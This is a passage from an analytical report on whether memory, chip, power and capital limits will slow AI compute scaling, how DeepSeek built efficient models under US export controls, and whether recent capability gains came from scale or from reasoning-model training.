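Training is less affected because the model processes all the tokens of a text at once, so each parameter is used for thousands of tokens each time the chip reads it. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since the model has to generate its attempts token by token before it can learn from them. Dettmers's argument about moving data is therefore weakest for pretraining and strongest for the long reasoning and reinforcement learning that have driven much of the recent progress.

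### Fu's reply

Fu answered in an essay, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary from his employer, Together AI, he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks current systems are nowhere near them. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover some of the rest. Fu also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet produced any models.

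Anjney Midha, the founder of the computing company AMP, also reports low utilisation. He says in PulseAugur's *AI scaling hinges on efficiency, not just more GPUs, says AMP founder* that some leading training runs use less than 10% of their chips' capacity, compared with 21% for GPT-3 and 46% for Google's PaLM. Midha has a commercial interest in this claim because AMP aims to distribute computing power more efficiently.

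PaLM's 46% utilisation is a realistic guide to the room for improvement. Going from 20% to 46% would get 2.3 times as much computation from the same chips. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that equals about seven months of growth. Even perfect utilisation, which nobody expects, would equal only 14 months. Fu is right that training could use chips more efficiently, but this would delay a hardware limit by about a year at most.

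Low utilisation in inference is weaker evidence for his argument. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the chip uses 0.2% of its capacity because it is waiting for memory, and better code for the calculation can't fix that. Single-digit utilisation may mostly reflect the bottleneck Dettmers describes.

Speculative decoding can use some of that idle capacity. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters once. If the large model accepts four tokens, it has read a quarter as much per token as it would generating them one at a time. The chip does more calculation in total, but its speed was limited by reading the parameters.

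In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a stronger claim for Fu's side. He says that designing the model, its software and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. DeepSeek, for example, shaped the "experts" in its network to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. But a hundredfold gain requires almost seven independent doublings, and Gundlach and colleagues found that separate gains in training methods usually multiply to less than expected. Fitting a model closely to one chip also has a drawback. Patel notes that DeepSeek's design is hard to run on Google's chips, a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

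The evidence from 2026 supports Fu's point about lagging models. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell much faster this year than before, whether because of newer hardware or better methods, although Dettmers had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. Dettmers's deadline has not passed, since his second year runs until December 2027.

The two men debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). The conversation ended with what to watch in 2026, including more varied hardware and designs beyond the classic transformer, such as state-space models. These keep a summary of fixed size instead of storing results for every earlier token, so the memory they read doesn't grow with the context. A memory shortage would make such designs more attractive. Pope also calls sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only part of its context, a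 big improvement, so the transformer may improve more than Dettmers suggests.

### The earlier forecast

The best-known study of the industry's limits, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. The limits were about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for power, 9 × 10²⁹ for chip production, 2 × 10³⁰ for the supply of data and 3 × 10³¹ for delays in moving data within and between chips, all with wide ranges. Epoch concluded that compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when a training run could use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

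So far the projection has held fairly well. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth gives 3.2 × 10²⁶ for spring 2025 and 5.1 × 10²⁷ for spring 2027. One outside estimate for Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 100,000 Hopper chips and released in early 2025, is 3 × 10²⁶. OpenAI could train a model with 4 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2027 at its site in Abilene, Texas, where 400,000 Blackwell chips are planned for 2026. The Abilene figure is calculated from the planned number of chips, and companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. Reinforcement learning also makes the totals harder to compare, because it uses chips less fully than pretraining does.

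In 2024, power seemed to be the closest limit. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel says the bottleneck is moving from power and data centres to chip manufacturing.

### Memory and chips

The clearest shortage is in memory. The contract price of a common 2 GB memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory and the basis of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026.

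SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and in July its chief executive said 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company has some reason to say this because it profits from high prices, and its third-quarter revenue was 328% higher than a year before. But its customers seem to believe the forecast. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and buyers would be unlikely to commit so far ahead if they expected a glut.

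Until now, AI companies have got more memory partly by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but they can't do this for long. Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will take about 70% of all DRAM this year. If they took the other 30% as well, their supply would grow by only 43%. Further growth has to come from denser chips and new factories. Sözcü cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that new supply will be limited until 2028, and one $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't open until 2030.

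The memory shortage therefore makes growth more expensive now and will probably slow it in 2027 and 2028. It is unlikely to stop growth, because factories are under construction and developers can use the memory they have more efficiently. Its effect on research may depend on the buyer. A large company with a long-term contract faces a high price. But the head of the Taiwanese memory maker TeamGroup warned in November that some customers may be unable to get what they need even if they are willing to pay, according to Sözcü. For those customers, the shortage limits how much they can buy, like the quota discussed earlier.

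The supply of processors may become the tighter limit later in the decade. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Dylan Patel expects these machines to be the final constraint by 2030, when they could cap the world's new AI hardware at around 200 gigawatts a year. Epoch estimated in 2024 that its projected training run for 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, so lithography would limit how many such runs and services the world could support at once long before it prevented any single run.

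### Power and construction

A shortage of electricity is more likely to raise costs than to stop growth, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years and draws 2 kilowatts including cooling. The hardware then costs $10,000 a year and the electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $1,750. If the price of power doubles, the total rises by only 15%, which would not deter a company willing to pay almost anything for more chips.

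A developer can therefore afford expensive alternatives to the grid. A utility may need years to study a large new connection and build the lines and substations for it, but the developer can install gas turbines at the site in the meantime, as xAI did in Memphis. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?*, argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The calculation supports their argument on price, but it doesn't cover places where a developer can get neither a connection nor turbines nor a permit. In those places, power delays the project however much the developer is willing to pay.

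Data centres also take time to build, though less than chip factories. In 2024 xAI fitted out an existing factory in Memphis with its first 100,000 chips in about four months. The Abilene site needed new buildings, and construction began the same year for an expansion in 2026. A wait of about two years doesn't reduce the rate of growth if companies order early enough, but they have to commit the money before they know how good the next model will be.

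### Capital spending

If compute grows fourfold a year and its price falls by 30% a year, spending has to grow 2.8-fold a year. From Dubach's figure of $500 billion for the largest cloud companies, spending would reach $1.4 trillion after one year, $3.9 trillion after two and $11 trillion after three, or about a third of the US economy. If Dettmers is right about chips and compute no longer gets cheaper, spending would reach $8 trillion after two years, and the financial limit would arrive less than a year sooner.

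The largest training runs can grow faster than total spending for a while if companies devote a larger share of their chips to them. If final runs still take about 10% of a laboratory's research compute, as estimated for OpenAI in 2024, using all the research compute for one run would allow a tenfold increase. That equals about 20 months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year, but it would leave no compute for experiments.

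Money is also the only one of these limits that could halt growth suddenly, because investors can change their minds within a month, while the world's stock of lithography machines can't shrink that fast. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's commitments to buy compute equal about 25 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly.

If it doesn't, the shortage could turn into a glut, because the memory factories ordered today will open just as demand falls. Howell (2026) raises this risk of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Dettmers adds that if better software improves models more than extra hardware does, the hardware becomes "a liability and not an asset". In that case new methods would cause the growth of compute to slow, rather than result from the slowdown, because companies would have less use for more compute.

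### Other kinds of hardware

Most proposals for new AI hardware try to bring calculation and memory closer together, and some of these designs are already on sale. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and fills it with SRAM, the very fast memory used in caches. Groq has built smaller chips on the same principle. In Davies and colleagues' model, a wafer-scale design reads its memory at 2,250,000 GB a second, more than 130 times Rubin's maximum. But each wafer holds only 11 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need seven. According to Ma and Patterson, LLMs soon became too large for the memory on both companies' chips, and both had to add conventional DRAM.

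Wafer-scale chips suit customers who will pay extra for fast answers. *Cerebras: Faster Tokens Please* (Xie et al., 2026) covers Cerebras's partnerships with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Davies and colleagues, who work for Nvidia, find that systems based on DRAM produce more tokens per dollar and per watt. Nvidia sells such systems, but SRAM's small capacity is undisputed.

In-memory computing puts small processors on the memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have both built examples, and Ma and Patterson estimate that the approach gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But programmers have to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that hardly need to communicate. Processors made with memory-chip methods are also slower and use more power. Ma and Patterson prefer to place the processor on a separate chip beside or beneath the memory. This gives only 2 to 5 times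 the usual bandwidth per watt, but the pieces can be about a thousand times larger. Stacking the chips makes them harder to cool.

They also recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. A stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a comparable HBM stack, and would read data at the same rate. Frequent writing wears flash out, so it suits a finished model's parameters, which don't change, but not a conversation that grows with each token. The flash maker SanDisk proposed the idea, and SK Hynix has joined its development. If it works, companies could run very large models with much less of the memory that is now scarce.

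Analogue chips store a model's parameters as electrical resistances. Applying voltages to them multiplies and adds the numbers in place, so the parameters don't have to move. Optical processors do similar arithmetic with light. Both have trouble with precision, and converting the results back to digital form cancels much of the saving. Neither has been used to train a leading LLM. Light is already useful for carrying data, however, and Google connects its AI chips through optical switches.

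None of these designs removes the need for better methods. Davies and colleagues calculate that future hardware could easily give each user more than 2,000 tokens a second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to generate several tokens at once. Text diffusion might provide the last of these, because it drafts many tokens together and then refines them. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion needs more calculation but not more memory, and calculation is relatively easy to supply. Transformers that write one token at a time have benefited from the past decade's hardware, but if memory stays scarce, the advantage could shift to methods like diffusion.

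### How to tell when a limit binds

High prices are not enough to show that a limit binds, because they also rise when demand surges and supply is growing quickly. What companies cannot use, or can no longer sell, is more informative:

| Observation | Likely limit |
| --- | --- |
| Finished chips wait in storage | Power or buildings |
| Data centres with power stand partly empty | Processors or memory |
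| Chip orders and memory prices fall together | Money, or less need for compute |
| Clusters grow but their utilisation falls | Memory bandwidth or connections between chips |

The size of the largest training runs is another test. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in spring 2028 and 8 × 10²⁸ a year later. If the largest runs of 2028 fall well short of that while companies are still bidding up the price of memory, limited supply will be the likely reason. If they fall short while memory gets cheaper, investors have probably lost confidence, or developers have found a better use for their money. Since companies seldom publish their training compute, signs of either situation will probably appear first in delivery times and supply contracts.

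## What laboratories with fewer chips have produced

American companies may reach a hardware limit in the next few years. Chinese laboratories have worked under one since 2022, when the United States began restricting the chips they could buy, so they are the best available test of whether scarcity leads to new methods. DeepSeek is the main case because it publishes detailed reports on how it builds its models.

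In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower links between chips, and the government barred those a year later. Nvidia's next version, the H20, calculated far more slowly but had fast memory. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

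The export controls have limited different aspects of chip performance at different times. The H800 had slow links between chips and the H20 had little computing power, but neither was short of memory by the standards of its day.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its parameters, whereas an ordinary "dense" transformer uses all of them. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. In total, 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

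DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the compute per token of a dense model of its size. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The dense model would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵.

V3's 18-fold reduction in compute is relative to a dense model of the same size, which would perform better. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, measured how much a model loses by leaving most of its parameters idle. It compared a 17.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 0.85 billion parameters active, to a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, and the sparse model used about a seventh of the dense model's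 compute. A dense model of the sparse model's own size would have needed about twenty times its compute. The study also found that the gain grows with the training budget, so the sevenfold figure doesn't transfer exactly to V3. If V3's gain were also about sevenfold, it would perform like a dense model with roughly 260 billion parameters.

Mixture of experts also increases the need for memory and for communication between chips. The chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would need nine H800s, not counting the memory for users' context. Each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. During V3's training, this communication took about as long as calculation, so DeepSeek arranged for the two to happen at the same time.

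Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score, lowering that number when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. The number affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

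Another of DeepSeek's methods, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory each conversation uses. A transformer normally stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's models store one much shorter vector per token, along with a small record of the token's position, and use trained matrices to recover the keys and values from it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of its hardware, reports that V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token in 16-bit storage, while the largest Llama 3.1 model needs 516. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 GB with V3 and 52 GB with the Llama model.

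V3 was also the first large open model whose developers did most of the training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. But 8 bits cover a narrow range. If one value in a large block is a thousand times bigger than the rest, scaling the block to fit that value pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek gives each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. The H800 also adds up long lists of 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of up to almost 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

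In 2025 DeepSeek added sparse attention. A small network scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then attends only to the highest-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the next version compresses the context first. Some layers merge the records of several neighbouring tokens into one and then select among the merged records. If each merged record covered four tokens, a million-token context would shrink to 250,000 records, and the model would attend to only a small share of those. Other layers merge many more tokens into each record and attend to all the records. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, because they usually matter most.

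V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the model needs 27% as much compute per token as the previous version, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored context. DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits and trains most of the model with a newer optimiser, Muon. It tested the code that runs the experts on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. That code overlaps communication with calculation so effectively that DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to increase link speed beyond a certain point.

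### The $5.6 million figure

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, a figure widely quoted in early 2025 as the model's cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took about 10% of the company's research compute, as estimates for other developers suggest, all of that compute would have cost about $56 million, excluding salaries.

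The saving is still large. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours on the better H100, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, for comparable or worse results. But Meta chose a dense design even though it had plenty of chips and knew about mixture of experts, so the gap reflects Meta's caution as much as DeepSeek's ingenuity. V3 also came out five months later, which accounts for a factor of about 1.6 at the usual estimate of threefold progress a year.

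### Inventing a method and adopting it

Most of these methods began in laboratories that were not short of chips:

| Method | Earlier version | What DeepSeek added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017 | Smaller experts, an expert shared by all tokens, balancing without a large penalty |
| Smaller attention memory | Google, 2019 | Compression into one short vector per token |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI, 2019 | A trained network that selects what to read, later applied to compressed records |
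| 8-bit training | Microsoft, 2023 | Separate scales for small groups, use in a very large model |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | A version that predicts the extra tokens in sequence |

DeepSeek improved on earlier methods. Google's 2019 method saves memory by making all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values, which can reduce quality somewhat. DeepSeek reports that its latent attention, which also saves memory, performs about as well as full attention, in which each head has its own keys and values. V3 can generate text about 1.8 times as fast by predicting an extra token at each step, because 80% to 90% of the extra tokens prove correct. But researchers at Google and OpenAI had the original ideas, and a shortage of chips in China can't explain that.

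The wish to save money seems to have been reason enough to adopt mixture-of-experts models. Scarcity could still explain why DeepSeek adopted them so early and so thoroughly, since a laboratory with few chips has more reason to accept the trouble of routing tokens among hundreds of experts. But the French company Mistral published a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the method, three months before DeepSeek released V2. Google had plenty of chips, and Mistral could buy any it could afford.

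Keller Jordan and other researchers developed Muon in 2024 while competing to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, showed in 2025 that it also worked on much larger models, and DeepSeek then adopted it for V4. V4's connections between layers also build on work from ByteDance. Chinese laboratories evidently learn a good deal from one another's publications, so a company's use of a method is weak evidence that its own chip shortage produced it.

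### What the shortage caused

The best evidence that hardware limits shaped DeepSeek's methods comes from the H800's slower links between chips. Zhao and colleagues report that the links within a machine run at 400 GB a second, down from 900 on the H100, "for regulatory compliance". Tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer's calculation across several chips, depends on those links. DeepSeek reduced V3's memory use enough to train it without tensor parallelism. An American rule made one resource scarce, and Chinese engineers found a way to use less of it, much as the theory of induced innovation predicts.

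V3's limit on traffic between machines is a less convincing example than it looks. The model sends each token to experts on at most four machines. Zhao and colleagues present this as a design for the H800, but the controls had slowed the links inside machines, not those between them. The method would have been at least as useful on an H100 cluster with the same network. DeepSeek removed the restriction in V4.

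The export controls explain latent attention even less well, since the H800 has as much memory as the H100. Memory bandwidth is scarce for everyone who serves LLMs, so an American company had the same incentive to invent it. Mixture of experts reduces computation, which was scarce because DeepSeek had few chips, but it also relies on communication between chips, which was slower on the H800.

The number of chips did matter. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the decision to install just over 2,000 to "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by Sanderson and colleagues. Both statements are good evidence that the controls were a burden. But Liang had also linked limited resources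 to DeepSeek's work on new model structures, which supports the view that hardware limits can lead to new methods.

Other explanations for DeepSeek's success are hard to rule out. It had 10,000 advanced chips from before the controls, and outsiders don't know how many more it has bought, rented or obtained on the black market, so they can't tell how scarce its compute was. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that already built its own low-cost computing clusters, so its habit of economizing may predate the controls.

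Another possible explanation is distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, some of V3's or R1's quality came from compute that OpenAI had paid for. But distillation would not explain the savings in memory or in calculation per token, because those follow from the network's design and anyone can check them in the published models.

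Two kinds of evidence would help to establish whether export controls caused Chinese laboratories' work on efficiency or only coincided with it. Internal research records would show whether DeepSeek began work on latent attention before it expected to run short of chips, and what it tried and rejected. Researchers could also compare Chinese laboratories with companies such as Mistral, which have similar budgets but are not subject to export controls. If the controls were the cause, the Chinese laboratories' share of work on efficiency should have risen relative to that of the other companies after October 2022 and not before.

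The changes in the rules provide another way to test whether the controls direct laboratories' research. A laboratory limited to H20s has little computing power but plenty of memory bandwidth, so scarcity should push it towards methods that save computation, even if they use more memory. If laboratories kept working on the same methods whichever chip they could get, the controls probably weren't directing them. Sales of the H200 would allow a further test, because a laboratory that gets more chips should abandon the workarounds that were worthwhile only during the shortage.

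### How much compute new methods have needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek V3 and added up the compute that the experiments in each original paper required. He then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit.

About half of the 36 methods Barnett examined would have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so they can be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine, however, need thousands of chips at once for a short time. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress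 in methods dramatically, and that the export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of an innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The cluster DeepSeek used for V3 would still be large enough, but a university laboratory's probably would not.

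DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3. The five are its version of mixture of experts, latent attention, balancing without a large penalty, its version of multi-token prediction, and a test of an existing method for filling in missing text. Barnett suspects that even this count overstates the company's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

DeepSeek's five innovations took a lot of compute to develop. By Barnett's estimates, latent attention took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% more than the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws, and three of the five are among the five entries in the catalogue that took the most compute. Even the one that took the least used 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the usual estimates for GPT-2. So DeepSeek could not have developed any of them under the GPT-2 limit with the experiments it ran, though half of all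 the innovations in the catalogue would have been possible.

DeepSeek, however, did not face such a limit, at least in its published experiments. Its five innovations together took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly a sixth of the compute used to pretrain V3. If the 10,000 chips that it owned before the controls were A100s running at 30% of their maximum speed, they could have done this work in about a week.

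Barnett stresses that his figures leave out failed attempts and early exploration, so they are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. If nine times as much compute was used on unpublished work, DeepSeek's week becomes more than two months. The figures also omit later tests at full scale, the earlier research each idea built on, methods that companies keep secret, and everything after pretraining.

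Barnett's other main caveat, which points the opposite way, is that the innovations in his list come from a time when the leading laboratories had abundant compute. Researchers under a strict limit would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for innovations that need less compute to develop and are more useful in smaller models. His count therefore measures only what researchers could have developed under such a limit without changing how they worked, and doesn't test whether scarcity makes them more inventive.

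The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency to two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. Barnett estimates that the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop and the Chinchilla laws about 10²³, more than 2,000 times as much. Under the GPT-2 limit, researchers would have found the transformer but not the Chinchilla laws.

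Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, ask which methods would still help a developer with little compute. They call such methods compute-independent, and their term for scale-dependent methods is "compute-dependent". They tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain over the unmodified model:

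| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation (keeps each layer's values in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent token positions) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shared keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

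They conclude that a developer could keep improving models even if its supply of compute stopped growing, since the methods in the first three rows help at both model sizes. But their best-known figure, a combined gain of 3.5, comes from the smaller model. The gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it seems to depend on scale. If the decline continued, these methods would help little in a large model, although developers of large models do use versions of two of them.

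The results in the last two rows are also less reliable than they look. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be above 1 by the paper's definition. The experiments were small and covered only two model sizes, and Sanderson and colleagues lacked the resources to test mixture of experts.

Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of what a developer can achieve despite hardware controls. Yet they class two of its main methods, mixture of experts and sparse attention, as compute-dependent, and estimate that compute-dependent methods have brought the largest gains. On that classification, DeepSeek succeeded because it had enough compute to benefit from these methods, and a laboratory with a few dozen chips would not have had enough. Sanderson and colleagues also suspect that well-supplied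 laboratories have an advantage in finding methods that need little compute, because they can test far more of them.

### How far behind the leaders

V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and slightly lower than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent tasks, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the lag on these tasks was probably about six months or more. V4 also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. DeepSeek made these comparisons itself, and they predate GPT-6 Astra.

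Even if the true lag is twice as long, V4 performs very well for the compute used to train it. By the rule of six, pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. This is better evidence of improving methods than any comparison with Meta or OpenAI because both models come from the same company, though some of the gain may come from better data.

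Efficiency alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's short lag. Outsiders estimate that xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, used about 30 times as much compute as V4-Pro's pretraining. If the leading models of 2026 used at least as much as Grok 3, and if effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, a lag of three to six months should mean that DeepSeek had only two to 3.5 times less effective compute. Its methods would have to be about ten times as efficient as its rivals' to account for the rest, which is hard to believe when the rivals can read its reports.

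Laboratories with fewer chips probably keep up partly because following takes less compute than leading. A laboratory a few months behind already knows that reasoning models work and which abilities are worth training, and it may be able to learn from the leaders' outputs. It can also concentrate on the tests that everyone reports, while the leaders use a good deal of compute on experiments that fail. A laboratory can therefore stay a few months behind for years without showing that it could have made the same progress alone. If the American laboratories stopped releasing better models for a year and DeepSeek's kept improving at the same rate, that would be much stronger evidence that DeepSeek's own methods were responsible for its progress.

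## Whether recent gains came from scale or from new methods

The leading language models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. For comparison, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

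Both sides of the scaling dispute cite this acceleration as evidence. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Defenders of scaling can argue that companies found another way to use compute to improve models. Doubters can argue that larger pretraining runs had not been enough and that someone had to find a new method first. Both descriptions are accurate, so the remaining question is how much of the gain came from compute and how much from the new method.

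### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the capabilities index, Epoch AI estimates gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

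The April 2024 break came five months before o1, which counts against this explanation. But a fitted line that can bend but not jump tends to bend before a sudden jump, so the date may not mean much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a break in the same month with a similar method. On simulated data with no acceleration, that method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

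The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The estimate of "almost twice as fast" therefore depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale.

The speed-up may not be general either. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would be hard to see.

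Two DeepSeek models separate the effects of scale and new methods more cleanly than any trend line. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 25 days later. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the older rate of 6 points a year. Almost all of the pretraining was the same, so the difference came from the new training and the longer answers it made possible.

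### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models allow a less controlled version of the same comparison. OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the index, about 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o, so more pretraining apparently still helped. But o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. In August GPT-5 scored 150.0. Every earlier GPT had used more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5's final training run probably used less than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

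Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total cost. The estimate is rough because the data were limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

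OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because this would have taken too long. Post-training needs practice tasks that people must first design, and a lot of testing, which costs more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

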